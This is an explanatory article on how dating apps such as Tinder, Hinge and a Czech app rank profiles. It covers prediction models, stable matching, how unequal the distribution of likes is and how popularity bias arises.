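# Dating-app recommendation objectives and the concentration of attention

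## How a dating app decides whom to show

A dating app lets people look for romantic partners online by browsing profiles, which usually contain a few photographs, an age, a rough location and some lines of text. Tinder and Hinge, both owned by the American company Match Group, are among the best known. A large city has far more profiles than anyone could look through, so the apps use software called recommender systems to choose which profiles each user sees and in what order. Engineers tune this software to increase something they can measure, such as likes, matches, the number of users who stay, or revenue.

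A dating app's choice of whom to show affects the people it ranks as well as the user who sees them. Profiles compete for places in the queue, so the ranking also divides attention among people, sometimes very unequally. Researchers disagree about how much of that inequality comes from the software and how much from users' own tastes. They also disagree about whether the targets an app can measure are reasonable proxies for what users want. Both questions depend on how the app makes each recommendation.

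### From a profile on a screen to a relationship

Suppose an app shows Clara's profile to Ben. Clara's exposure, the number of times her profile appears to other people, goes up by one. Ben can skip her or send a like, which on Tinder means swiping right. If he likes her, they match only if Clara opens the app, comes across his like and likes him back. A match usually opens a chat. Some research papers call a match a "date", although the two people have not met. After matching, they may write to each other, swap phone numbers, meet, meet again and become a couple.

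Logins, likes, skips, matches and messages all pass through the company's servers, but it has less data on what happens afterwards. A phone number in the chat is often the last trace. Hinge lists phone-number exchanges, along with likes, skips and matches, among the data that feed its matching algorithm. Dates happen outside the app, so the company can ask about them afterwards or guess. Match Group's chief executive said in August 2025 that he watches match rates, contact exchanges and "inferred" meetings in person, according to Investment Wiki's *Match Group:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*. Relationships are even harder to detect, because an account may go quiet when its owner has fallen in love or has given up, and the company can't tell which from login data alone.

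### Predicting each step

*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed public description of a working system, the one used by CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with more than 1.5 million cumulative users. CoupLink uses four models every day. Men send most of the opening likes on this app, so Ben is the sender in this example. The first model estimates the probability that Ben will use the recommendation feature tomorrow. The second estimates his like rate for Clara, which is the probability that he likes her profile rather than skipping it when he sees it. The third estimates the probability that Clara logs in within the next seven days, since a like can wait for her. The fourth estimates the probability that she returns Ben's like when she sees it.

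All four are yes-or-no predictions. CoupLink makes them with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The company trains the models on registration details and usage logs and updates them daily. It does not disclose the exact list of inputs.

Sekiya and colleagues evaluate the models mainly by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. CoupLink's models score 0.916 for the sender's login, 0.906 for his like, 0.863 for the receiver's login and 0.800 for her returned like. The returned like is the hardest of the four to predict, but the model still does much better than chance.

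One weakness of usage logs is that they contain a like or a skip only when someone has seen the profile, so they hold much more data about people the app shows often than about people it rarely shows.

A profile's position in the list matters too. Researchers usually assume that users look at the top of a list more than the bottom. In a common version of this assumption, given by Tomita (2026) in *MODE*, a paper on recommendation for job sites and dating platforms, a user examines the profile at position *k* with probability 1/*k*. The tenth profile is then a tenth as likely to be examined as the first. CoupLink's researchers instead assume that the user looks at every profile up to a fixed number and ignores the rest. Under either assumption, a profile ranked low enough has little or no chance of being seen.

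### Multiplying the steps together

A match needs every step to happen, so the natural estimate is a product. Once the app has put Clara in Ben's recommendations:

**probability of a match = P(Ben logs in) × P(Ben likes Clara) × P(Clara logs in) × P(Clara likes Ben back)**

The two liking terms are conditional. Ben's counts only the times he has logged in, and Clara's counts only the times she has logged in and seen that he liked her.

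This example uses invented numbers and adds a second woman, Dana, for comparison. Ben logs in with probability 0.8. He likes Clara's profile with probability 0.5, she logs in with probability 0.9, and she returns his like with probability 0.05, because she is popular and choosy. The probability of a match is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.018. Ben is less likely to like Dana's profile (0.3) and she logs in less often (0.6), but she is more likely to return his like (0.25), so the probability of a match is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.036. An app that ranks by Ben's likes would put Clara first, while one that ranks by matches would put Dana first because her score is twice Clara's.

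Ben's own login rate doesn't affect his list, because it multiplies every woman's score equally. It matters when the app has to compare pairs across users, for instance to decide which of several men should see Dana today.

Tomita lists arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means among the alternatives to multiplication that designers have tried for combining two people's interest. The arithmetic mean cannot distinguish Ben and Clara, whose interest is lopsided, from Ben and Dana, whose interest is fairly mutual, because both pairs' like rates average 0.275. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller number, so it gives about 0.09 for the first pair and 0.27 for the second. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) treats the product of the two like probabilities as a conventional, widely used method. Its advantage over the means is that the result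 is itself a probability, provided the inputs are accurate. Errors in the inputs compound, so if four estimates are multiplied and each is 20% too high, the product is about double the true figure.

The product also ignores everyone else on the app. How likely Clara is to answer Ben surely depends on how many other likes she has waiting. Tomita's model accounts for this by assuming that the receiver goes through her admirers in order of preference and pays less attention to those further down. Ben's chance then falls whenever the app shows Clara to men she likes better, which Ben can't see or influence.

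### Objectives, proxies and what users get

An objective is the quantity a recommender is designed to maximize. In the example, "likes" and "matches" are different objectives, and Ben's attention goes to different women depending on which one the app maximizes. Tomita describes the expected total number of matches as the typical main objective of a matching platform. CoupLink also gives great weight to the probability that a user gets at least one match, on the grounds that a first match greatly increases users' satisfaction and their likelihood of staying. Ten matches count the same toward the total whether one woman gets them all or ten women get one each, but in the second case ten women have a match instead of one.

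People rarely sign up to a dating app for the matches themselves, and Sekiya and colleagues call a match "only an intermediate outcome". A proxy objective is a measurable objective that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Designers have good reason to use proxies, because measures closer to what users want provide less data. Likes arrive in huge numbers within minutes and supply the data a prediction model needs, whereas relationships are rare, slow to form and mostly invisible to the company.

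The proxies stand in for user welfare, which is how well the app serves users by their own aims, with time, money and distress counted against it. A match that nobody follows up doesn't improve welfare, and one that leads to three weeks of messages and then silence may well reduce it. Some users want a spouse and others want company for the weekend, so no single column in the company's database could measure welfare for everybody. Tomita, following earlier work, calls the expected number of matches "social welfare". The term is standard in that literature, but the measure leaves out what the matches led to and how much time, money and distress they involved.

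### Why people are harder to recommend than films

A dating app is a reciprocal recommender, which is software that recommends people to each other and succeeds only when both sides agree. Job sites are the other standard example. A film service, by contrast, succeeds if the viewer enjoys the film it recommends. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, describe how reciprocal recommenders differ from ordinary ones, and two of the differences matter a great deal for dating.

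Recommending a person more often does not always benefit them, because they have limited time to respond. Unlike a film, which a million people can stream at once, a person with a hundred new likes cannot hold a hundred conversations. Abdollahpouri and colleagues warn that popular users can feel swamped and leave, and they advise recommending such users only when the system is highly confident that they will reciprocate.

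The other is that someone who finds a partner may delete the app, whereas someone who enjoys a film comes back for another. Abdollahpouri and colleagues see conflicting incentives for the app's owner, because the best result for a user would be to find a partner at once and never return. Whether companies act on that incentive is contested. The software also has less data to work with, because a dater may need only a few interactions before leaving for good, while a reader might rate dozens of books.

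### What Tinder has disclosed

In January 2016 Tinder's then chief executive, Sean Rad, told the magazine Fast Company that the app gave each user an internal score, which the company called an "Elo score" after the system for rating chess players. In chess, beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Similarly, a like from a Tinder user with a high score was worth more than one from a user with a low score. Rad insisted that the score measured more than looks, and Refinery29's *This Is How Tinder Rates Your Desirability* (2016) mentions two other factors, whether a user listed a workplace or education and how often the people a user liked returned the like.

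Accounts differ on what Tinder did with the score. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Tinder scraps desirability scores* reports that Tinder showed people to others with similar scores. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Changes Algorithms and Removes 'Elo Scores'* reports that it moved high scorers up the stack. These policies would spread attention very differently, since the first would show popular users mostly to each other and the second would show them to everyone. Tinder may have done some of both.

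In March 2019 Tinder announced that it no longer relied on Elo. It said the new system adjusted a user's potential matches each time somebody liked or rejected that user's profile, and that the new order took effect within about a day. Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019) said this sounded much like the old system. A version of the announcement updated in July 2022 lists four inputs: recent activity, the likes and rejections that members send, profile details such as interests, and location. In its current help pages, Tinder puts activity first, adds the similarity of photos to ones the user has liked before, and confirms that it considers how often people like or reject the user's own profile.

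Tinder has retired its named score but still uses the information behind it to rank profiles. Its statements do not rule out an internal estimate of general popularity. In March 2024, Mozilla's *Tinder* (2024) noted that a $499-a-month subscription offered visibility to Tinder's most "sought after" profiles, and found this a weird promise from a company that says it does not rank users by desirability.

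Tinder's newer feature, Chemistry, has a different stated aim, which is to make recommendations with a high chance of starting a conversation, one step beyond a match. Its inputs include users' answers to questions and, for those who opt in, an analysis of their photographs.

### Hinge and the stable-matching algorithm

Hinge has named an algorithm it used, Gale-Shapley. The app combined it with machine learning in Most Compatible, a feature launched in July 2018 that suggested one person a day, according to Engadget's *Hinge uses AI to suggest a 'most compatible' date every day* (2018).

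The economists David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm in 1962. It starts from two groups of people, each of whom has ranked the members of the other group, and looks for a stable matching, in which no two people both prefer each other to the partners they got. In the first round, everyone on one side proposes to their favourite. Each person on the other side provisionally keeps the best proposal and rejects the rest. In each later round, those who were rejected propose to their next choice, and anyone holding a proposal may drop it for a better one. When no rejected proposer has anyone left to ask, the provisional pairs become final. Economists also call the procedure deferred acceptance because no acceptance is final until the end.

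Suppose Ben and Karl both like Clara best, and Clara prefers Karl. Both propose to her, she keeps Karl, and Ben then proposes to Dana, who accepts. Ben still prefers Clara, but she would not leave Karl for him, so the matching is stable. On an app, the software simulates these rounds of proposals using predicted preferences, so the stability of the result depends on how accurate the predictions are.

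The original version assumes that all the pairs form at once and that each person gets exactly one partner. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that this is rarely true of recommendations, though a single daily suggestion comes fairly close. If the pairing is one-to-one, it also spreads attention, because a very popular user can be suggested to only one person that day. For longer lists, Sekiya and colleagues use a version in which each receiver can hold many proposals, up to a cap. They prove that when both sides rank each other by match probability, the algorithm gives the same answer as sorting all possible pairs by that probability and working down the list, skipping any pair in which one person is already full. This shortcut makes the method fast enough for a large platform.

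Hinge advertised that in early trials a Most Compatible suggestion was eight times as likely to lead to a date, according to Global Dating Insights' *Hinge Releases New Most Compatible Feature* (2018). VIDA Select's *Hinge Most Compatible* gives a more modest version, in which testers swapped phone numbers eight times as often and Hinge took this as a sign of more dates. VIDA Select sells dating services and is not a strong source, but its version fits better with what an app can record.

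In January 2024, a Hinge spokesperson still described the app's system as a variation on Gale-Shapley plus machine learning, according to the Fortune article *Hinge's CEO insists the app doesn't have an 'attractiveness score'* (Ventresca, 2024). Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder and chief executive at the time, told Fortune that the app builds a "taste profile" from whom a user likes and who likes the user back, and gives the two equal weight. He said the exception was Standouts, a separate feed of profiles that attract a lot of attention, where the ranking gives more weight to whom the viewer will like than to who will like the viewer back.

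In 2025 Hinge introduced a new deep-learning recommender. Match Group's *Tinder Transformation Advances, Hinge Grows Revenue 25% Year-Over-Year* (2025) credits it with a 15% increase in matches and contact exchanges since March of that year. The increase does not show how those matches were distributed among users. Hinge now says the recommender uses preferences, dealbreakers and past behaviour to estimate both whom a user might like and who might like that user. The explanation does not mention the Gale-Shapley algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether Hinge still uses it.

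### What remains undisclosed

Some other companies have been more specific about what they predict. According to Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system*, last updated in March 2025, the app ranks profiles by how likely the viewer is to like them or have a conversation. The document also lists a prediction of how long the viewer will spend looking. The German app LOVOO gives more detail in *Use of recommendation systems* (2025). Its score takes into account activity, the predicted probability of a mutual like, and whether the person pays for a Premium subscription, behaves like a spammer, or has been getting too little visibility. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

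LOVOO lists its parameters but not their weights, so a reader cannot work out whether paying for Premium counts for more than being overlooked. Tinder and Hinge describe their matching algorithms as proprietary. Apart from McLeod's remark about equal weighting, their public explanations give no numbers for how the inputs combine, and do not specify exactly which quantity the software maximises or how exposure is distributed among users.

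## How unequal attention is, and how much users' choices explain

Most of what outsiders know about inequality on dating apps comes from counts of the likes or messages people receive. Those counts are very uneven, though how uneven depends on the measure, and some of the best-known figures are wrong or based on very little evidence.

### Measuring inequality

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, take every possible pair of people, find the difference between their amounts, add up the differences, and divide by the number of people times the total amount. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives it in this form:

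**G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) ÷ (n × sum of all x)**

Suppose five women receive 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12 likes, for a total of 20. The differences between the ten possible pairs add up to 56, so the Gini is 56 ÷ (5 × 20) = 0.56. If one woman received all 20 likes, the Gini would be 0.8, the highest possible value for five people. With thousands of people, the maximum is very close to 1. National income Ginis typically fall between 0.2 and 0.4 (Bokányi and Hannak, 2019, *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*).

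A top share is simpler. The most popular fifth of these women, which is one woman, gets 12 of the 20 likes, or 60%.

Network researchers also use centralisation, which compares the most popular person's total lead over everyone else with the largest total possible. Suppose 20 men could have liked these five women. The other four women trail the leader by 12, 11, 10 and 7 likes, which adds up to 40. In the most extreme case, all 20 men like one woman and nobody else gets a like, so the gaps add up to 80. Centralisation is therefore 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. This measure ignores how likes are divided among the other women. If those four had received two likes each, centralisation would still be 0.5, while the Gini would drop to 0.40. Centralisation also depends on the number of men. With 40 men and the same likes, it would be 0.25.

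These measures describe inequality among women or among men, not the gap between the sexes. Bokányi and Hannak point out that the Gini does not depend on the average. If five men get 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12 likes and five women get 0, 10, 20, 50 and 120, both groups have the same Gini, although the women get ten times as many likes. A man who complains that he gets no likes may be describing his place among men, the gap between men and women, or both.

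A small number of likes can also raise the Gini, because likes come in whole units. *Selective Exposure shapes the Facebook News Diet* (2019) shows that when there are fewer likes than people to receive them, the lowest possible Gini equals the share of people who must go without. If 100 men share 40 likes, the Gini is at least 0.6, even if no man gets more than one. A high Gini among men over a short period can therefore be partly due to men getting few likes.

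### Hinge's figures from 2017

The most widely quoted numbers come from Aviv Goldgeier, an engineer at Hinge who analysed the app's likes in 2017. The top 1% of men received more than 16% of all likes sent to men, and the top 1% of women received just over 11% of those sent to women, according to Quartz's *These statistics show why it's so hard to be an average man*. Half of the likes sent to women went to 25% of the women, while half of those sent to men went to 15% of the men, as Edmunds reported in *Hinge Growth Engineer Explains How Likes Are Distributed On The Dating App*. By both measures, likes were more concentrated among men than among women. The figures predate Most Compatible and Hinge's 2025 recommender, so they are not a guide to the app today.

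Published Gini coefficients differ. Edmunds quotes Goldgeier's post for Hinge, which put the Gini at 0.376 for straight women and 0.542 for straight men. Quartz gives 0.63 for women and 0.73 for men. Quillette's *Attraction Inequality and the Dating Economy* (2019) gives 0.324 for women and 0.542 for men.

Quillette's Gini coefficient for women, the only figure that differs from the Hinge post, is probably a copying error. The article links to the post, gives the same figure for men, and repeats the post's remark that women's likes would rank 75th among 149 countries for inequality.

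Quartz's two Gini figures are harder to explain, because both are too high to describe the same distribution as the Hinge post. If half of all likes go to a quarter of the women, the Gini can be at most 0.5, which it reaches when half the women share all the likes equally and the other half get none. For men, with half of the likes going to 15%, the maximum is 0.70.

Quartz's version may have included users who had received no likes, while the Hinge post left them out. Adding such users raises a Gini by a predictable amount, and the increases from 0.376 to 0.63 and from 0.542 to 0.73 both fit a population in which about 41% had no likes. Because that share is the same for both sexes, these users seem more likely to be abandoned accounts than unpopular people. Neither article mentions counting different users, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, including users with no likes raised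 the men's Gini by more than the difference between men and women in the Hinge post.

Comparisons with countries added to the confusion because they used different measures. Goldgeier compared the likes with national income Ginis from the CIA World Factbook and ranked Hinge's men eighth among the most unequal countries. Quartz used wealth, which is usually much more concentrated than income, and found the men's likes about as unequal as wealth in Germany.

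The numbers have also changed in retelling. Fortune (2024) wrote that about 20% of men get most matches, and attributed the figure to a Hinge analyst who leaked it in 2017 and then quickly deleted it. If this refers to Goldgeier's analysis, the original counted likes, found that 15% of men received half of them, and appeared in Hinge's own series of staff interviews. Matches may be distributed quite differently from likes, because a man with hundreds of likes won't return them all.

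### The "Tinder economy"

Another famous estimate, for Tinder, comes from an anonymous blogger called Worst-Online Dater, who calculated that the bottom 80% of men compete for the bottom 22% of women, while the top 78% of women compete for the top 20% of men. The blogger also calculated a Gini coefficient for the "Tinder economy". The New Zealand Initiative's *Tinder Economy* repeated the result that Tinder was more unequal than 95.1% of the world's countries, but called the estimate rough.

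*Two Tinder Experiments* describes how a blogger collected data by setting up fake accounts with stock photographs of men and questioning 27 of the women who matched with them. The sample is tiny and excludes every woman who rejected the fake profiles. The answers were also self-reported, which the blogger admitted left them open to bias.

Even honest answers from a large sample would not be enough to calculate a Gini. A woman can report how often she swipes right, but the distribution of likes among men depends on whether other women choose the same men. If tastes differed enough, each woman could like one man in five and every man could still receive the same number of likes. The blogger therefore had to assume how much women agree, which is most of what the Gini is supposed to measure, so the estimate is weak evidence about Tinder at any date.

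### A Czech app that ranked by distance

Much better data come from an app that, according to its makers, did not rank people by popularity. In *It takes two to tango*, Topinkova and Diviak (2025) studied a Czech dating app that operated from 2016 to 2019 and showed users whoever was closest to them, one profile at a time. Pressing "Date now" served as a like. The other person got a notification immediately and had 24 hours to accept. Accepting made a match and opened a chat.

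The researchers analysed heterosexual users from July 2017 in the country's two largest cities, Prague (2,321 users) and Brno (624), including anyone who had sent or received at least one like. They first removed 54 women's accounts that had received at least 30 likes and accepted them all, because these were probably bots.

| Likes received in July 2017 | Men, Brno | Women, Brno | Men, Prague | Women, Prague |
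|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 35.23 | 4.22 | 52.71 |
| Median | 1 | 18 | 2 (printed as 22.5) | 22.5 (printed as 2) |
| Standard deviation | 2.27 | 43.83 | 6.16 | 75.41 |
| Standard deviation ÷ mean | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
| Centralisation | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The published table almost certainly swaps the men's and women's medians for Prague. If the median man had received 22.5 likes, half of the men would have received at least that many, and the mean for all men would be at least 11.25, but it is 4.22. Swapping the medians removes the contradiction and gives a pattern like Brno's. The article also seems to misstate the share of women in Prague as 24.9%. The means are consistent only if the share was 23.9%, so the calculations below use that figure.

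Women received about 22 times as many likes per head as men in Brno and 12 times as many in Prague. Likes were also very unevenly distributed within each sex. The most popular woman in Brno received 204, while half of the women received 18 or fewer. To test whether chance could explain this, Topinkova and Diviak created 1,000 random versions of each network, in which every user sent the same number of likes as in the real one but to randomly chosen people. Likes were more concentrated in the real networks than in any of the random versions, for both sexes and in both cities.

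Whether the hierarchy is steeper among women or men depends on the measure. Topinkova and Diviak conclude from the centralisation scores that it is steeper among women. In Brno, the most popular woman had likes from 41% of the city's men, while a centralisation of 0.15 implies that the most popular man had about 20 likes, from roughly 16% of the women. Centralisation reflects this difference in reach. However, the man had about 13 times as many likes as the average man, while the woman had six times as many as the average woman. The standard deviation divided by the mean, which measures spread relative to the average, is also higher among men in Brno and nearly the same for both sexes in Prague.

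Some of the men's relative spread comes from luck, which matters more when people receive few likes. If every man in Brno had been equally likely to receive each like, the ratio would still have been about 0.8, because men averaged only 1.58 likes. For women, who averaged 35, it would have been less than 0.2. Assuming that likes arrive independently, removing the variance due to luck leaves a ratio of 1.20 for men and 1.23 for women. So likes in Brno seem to have been spread about as unequally among men as among women, which fits neither the article's conclusion nor the popular belief that inequality is mainly a male problem.

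The men's counts also include likes that women sent in return for a man's like. In Brno 27% of all likes were part of a match, and in Prague 38%. Women sent so few likes that these figures imply about nine in ten of the women's likes were part of a match. A man's total probably depended a good deal on how many women he had liked, so it is a poor measure of how attractive women found him.

### Aiming higher

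*Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (Bruch and Newman, 2018) found a hierarchy in the United States similar to the one in the later Czech study. It analysed messages sent in January 2014 among about 187,000 heterosexual users of a popular free dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Most people received a handful of first messages at most, while a few received a great many. The most popular person in the four cities, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504, or about one every half hour throughout the month.

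Bruch and Newman measured desirability using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to account for who wrote to each person as well as how many people did. Everyone starts with a score of 1. Each person then passes on 85% of their score, divided equally among the people they have messaged, and this step repeats until the scores settle. A message therefore counts the most when it comes from someone desirable who writes to few people. Because men sent over 80% of first messages, the researchers also included replies to capture whom the women were interested in. They then ranked the men and the women in each city from 0, the least desirable, to 1.

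Users most often wrote to people of roughly their own rank, but their other messages tended to go to people ranked higher. On average, men wrote to women 26% further up the ranking than themselves, and women wrote to men 23% further up. Messages sent up the ranking often went unanswered. The reply rate from women ranked above the man writing to them never exceeded 21%, and men were more than twice as likely to hear back from women ranked below them. People who aimed high sent fewer, longer messages, but the extra length mostly made no difference to their chances of a reply.

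If most people message others ranked somewhat above themselves, messages concentrate on the highest-ranked people without any help from software. The size of this effect is uncertain because the measure partly builds it in. People who receive many messages usually get high scores, so messages will tend to go to people with high scores whatever the senders intend. Bruch and Newman acknowledge this in a note, but argue that the shape of the distribution, its consistency across cities and the difference between men and women are still informative. Replies also affect the scores, so the pattern in reply rates is less independent than it looks.

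The same difficulty arises in Brno, where Topinkova and Diviak found that men liked women who were more popular than themselves, while women liked men who were slightly less popular. The average woman had 35 likes, but the average like went to a woman with about 90, because popular women receive most of the likes. This effect and the huge gap in likes between the sexes account for nearly all of the measured difference in popularity between men and the women they liked. Women's apparent preference for less popular men has a similar cause, since almost any man available to them had fewer likes than they did. The men they chose were more popular than randomly chosen men.

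The researchers' comparison of likes with matches is more informative. In both cities, men were much closer in popularity to the women they matched with than to the women they liked, so women rejected many of the likes they received from much less popular men.

### Sex ratio and selectivity

Much of the gap between men and women follows from how many of each are on the app. Suppose there are four men for every woman and everyone sends ten likes. Each woman receives 40 and each man receives 2.5, so women get 16 times as many. The sex ratio counts twice, because women receive likes from a larger group and men divide the likes of a smaller one:

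**women's likes ÷ men's likes (received per head) = (likes sent per man ÷ likes sent per woman) × (men ÷ women)²**

In Brno there were 3.9 men for every woman, and men sent 1.45 times as many likes per head as women did. Squaring the sex ratio gives about 15, and multiplying that by 1.45 gives the observed 22-fold gap. In Prague there were 3.2 men for every woman, and men sent 1.23 times as many likes per head, so the same calculation gives a 12.5-fold gap. In both cities the sex ratio contributed far more to the gap than the difference in how many likes men and women sent.

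The ratio of men to women explains less of the gap in messages received where their numbers are closer to equal. The American site had about 55 men for every 45 women, which on its own would lead women to receive 1.5 times as many first messages as men. *Structure of Online Dating Markets in U.S. Cities* (Bruch and Newman, 2019) reports that they received four times as many, so most of the gap came from men's habit of writing first. The ratio of men to women also varied within cities, and the groups of users in their early twenties in Chicago and Seattle had nearly two men per woman.

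Estimates of the sex ratio on current apps differ. Sinokki (2025), in *On Male Plight on Tinder*, puts the ratio on Tinder at three men to one woman, which would produce a ninefold gap even if men and women behaved identically. The Survey Center on American Life's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Dating Statistics* reports a 2025 SSRS poll in which 57% of Americans using online dating platforms were men and 38% were women. The gap would be a little over twofold at that ratio. The same article cites Pew Research Center findings that nearly two-thirds of men dating online had felt insecure about how few matches they got, compared with 40% of women, while most women felt overwhelmed by the attention.

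The Bold Italic, an online magazine, published a chart based on data that Tinder users had uploaded to a website called SwipeStats. The typical woman swiped on about 150 profiles a day and liked 5% of them, or roughly 7 or 8, while the typical man swiped on about 125 and liked 53%, or roughly 66. If everyone behaved this way and there were three men per woman, the average woman would receive about 80 times as many likes as the average man. SwipeStats' *The Tinder 80/20 Rule* puts women's like rate at about 12%, which would reduce the ratio to about 33. Neither ratio deserves much weight, because people who upload their data may be unlike other users. In both sources, men like a far larger share of the profiles they see than women do.

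Selectivity can also increase inequality within a sex, but only if people agree about whom to like. If all women ranked men in the same order and each liked the top 5%, those men would get all the likes and the Gini would be 0.95. If each woman liked the top 53%, it would be 0.47. Without agreement, likes would be spread almost evenly among men at either rate, apart from luck. Quartz also uses selectivity to explain the Hinge figures, suggesting that women contact men first less often and that many do so only for a really attractive man.

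These like rates do not necessarily reflect fixed differences in what men and women want. *Physical attractiveness far outweighs other traits in online dating success* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 2025 study of over 5,000 swiping decisions, in which looks mattered far more than any other trait and men and women weighed traits in nearly identical ways. Bruch and Newman think that women replied less often than men on the American site because they received more messages and could be choosier. *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experimental finding that the usual difference in selectivity disappears in speed dating when women do the approaching. Someone's selectivity seems to depend partly on how many offers they have and on who is expected to move first, and an app's design can affect both.

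Tan and colleagues go further and show how a small difference in who makes first contact could grow by itself. In their mathematical model there are as many women as men and everyone follows the same rule. People have a preferred number of new contacts per week, say, counting those they send and those they receive. They also have an expectation, *s*, of how much of that number should come from others. While they are below their preferred total they send more and more, and they speed up faster the further their incoming contacts are from what they expected. Writing *m* for the contacts each man sends and *w* for those each woman sends, both as fractions of the preferred total, the model is:

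**rate of change of m = (1 − m − w) × |s − w|**
**rate of change of w = (1 − m − w) × |s − m|**

Suppose men start by sending 0.11 and women 0.09, and everyone expects 0.6. Women receive slightly more than men, so they feel less of a shortfall and increase their sending more slowly. When everyone reaches the preferred total, men are sending 0.55 and women 0.45, so the gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.10. With much lower expectations, the gap would have shrunk.

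The model does not explain why men start ahead, and Tan and colleagues claim only that the mechanism is enough to widen a gap. The gap can widen even if nobody's tastes differ. Whether real users adjust their behaviour this way is an open question. To answer it, researchers would need to follow individuals over time and measure what they expect.

### Exposure times like rate

None of the counts so far separates what users chose from what the app showed them. The number of likes a person receives is a product:

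**likes received = exposure × like rate**

Suppose Clara receives 200 likes in a month and Dana receives 40. Those totals don't show how much of the difference comes from viewers' responses and how much from exposure. If the app showed each of them 1,000 times, 20% of viewers liked Clara and 4% liked Dana, so the whole fivefold difference comes from viewers' responses. If it showed Clara 1,000 times and Dana 250 times, the like rates were 20% and 16%, so most of the difference comes from exposure.

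The Hinge figures from 2017 show that likes were concentrated, but they don't show whether Hinge's algorithm caused the inequality. The same figures could come from an app that showed everyone equally often to users with similar tastes, or from one that promoted a few profiles to users with varied tastes.

The American data cover demographics and messages but also lack a record of profile views. Bruch and Newman argue in their 2019 article that the site's "user-driven" matching reduced its influence on whom people chose. This is a reason to attribute more of the inequality in attention to users' choices, but it is much weaker evidence than a record of who saw whom.

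Topinkova and Diviak's data are the best evidence here that much of the inequality comes from users themselves. Likes on the app they studied were highly concentrated, even though its makers said it had no rule that favoured popular people. If that description is correct, attention on a dating app can be unequal without a popularity ranking.

Exposure on the Czech app was probably still unequal. Someone living near a university would have been close to more users than someone in a distant suburb, and a person who deleted the app after a day would have had little time to be seen. The researchers did not know which profiles each user had viewed. In their random networks, anyone in the city could receive any like, so the extra concentration they found could come from location and time on the app as well as from taste. The result also does not show how much a popularity ranking would add to concentration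 on an app that used one.

Even with exposure records, differences in exposure can't be attributed entirely to the algorithm, or differences in like rate entirely to users' choices. Users affect their own exposure by logging in often or setting a wide age range, and other people's filters affect it too. If an app shows people more often after they receive likes, earlier choices also affect later exposure. The like rate, in turn, depends on which viewers the app picks. If the app shows Clara to men who are predicted to like her and Dana to whichever men are nearby, Clara's like rate will be higher even if the two women are equally attractive to men in general.

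Companies have the records needed to start on this. In *Polar Similars*, Levy, Markell and Cerf (2019) analysed more than 421 million potential matches on Hinge, dating from before November 2015, to study which similarities lead two people to exchange contact details. The records included cases in which one user saw another and rejected them, so they cover exposure as well as likes. At the time, Hinge gave each user between 10 and 21 profiles a day, depending on how many people were available and how active the user was. Similar data could show how much exposure differs between popular and unpopular users, which any test of whether an algorithm favours popular people has to measure. To compare like rates fairly, a company could also show a small share of profiles to randomly chosen users within the same age and distance limits, so that Clara and Dana would have similar audiences.

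## Ranking people by expected likes or matches

An app that aims for likes or matches can score every pair of users and fill each person's list with the highest scorers. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it makes the best choice for each list without considering the others. It is quick to run, but it tends to put the same few people at the top of everyone's list.

### Three viewers and three candidates

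Suppose Ben, Karl and Tom each have time to look at one profile today, and the app can show each of them Clara, Dana or Eva. Each man has a 0.5 probability of matching with Clara, 0.4 with Dana and 0.3 with Eva. A greedy method shows Clara to all three men, so the app can expect 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 matches, all with Clara. If it showed each man a different woman, it could expect 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 matches, shared among the three women.

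Sharing reduces the number of matches by a fifth and leaves Clara and some of the men worse off. The man who sees Eva has a 0.3 chance of a match when he could have had 0.5.

The greedy list also exaggerates the differences between the women. Dana is four-fifths as likely as Clara to match, yet she gets no exposure, and she would still get none if her probability were 0.49.

Differing tastes weaken this effect. Suppose each man's probability of matching with each woman is either 0.15 above or 0.15 below her average, with equal chance, and the app knows which. Clara then comes first on 62.5% of lists, Dana on 25% and Eva on 12.5%. Exposure is still more unequal than the women's average appeal (5:2:1 compared with 5:4:3), but all three women get some. If each man's best prospect happened to be a different woman, the app could spread exposure evenly without losing any expected matches. Small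 differences in taste don't help, though. If the differences were 0.04 instead of 0.15, Clara would still come first on every list.

Tastes also have to be predictable. If the app can't predict which men prefer Dana, it can only rank the women by their averages, and Clara goes back to the top of every list. So an app with little data about individual preferences will tend to show everyone the same generally popular people.

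### How past likes feed back into exposure

Popularity bias means showing popular users more often than others because they are popular. It can grow by itself if an app estimates popularity from past likes, because users can only get likes from people who see their profiles.

Suppose 20% of viewers like Clara and 16% like Dana, and the app first shows them equally often. In each later round, it divides exposure between them in proportion to the likes they got in the previous round. Clara gets 1.25 times as much exposure as Dana in the second round, 1.56 times in the third and more than nine times in the eleventh, although her like rate is only a quarter higher. If the two women had the same like rate and Clara got a lucky early lead, the app would tend to preserve that lead indefinitely. Dividing exposure in proportion to like rate instead of number of likes would keep the ratio at about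 1.25.

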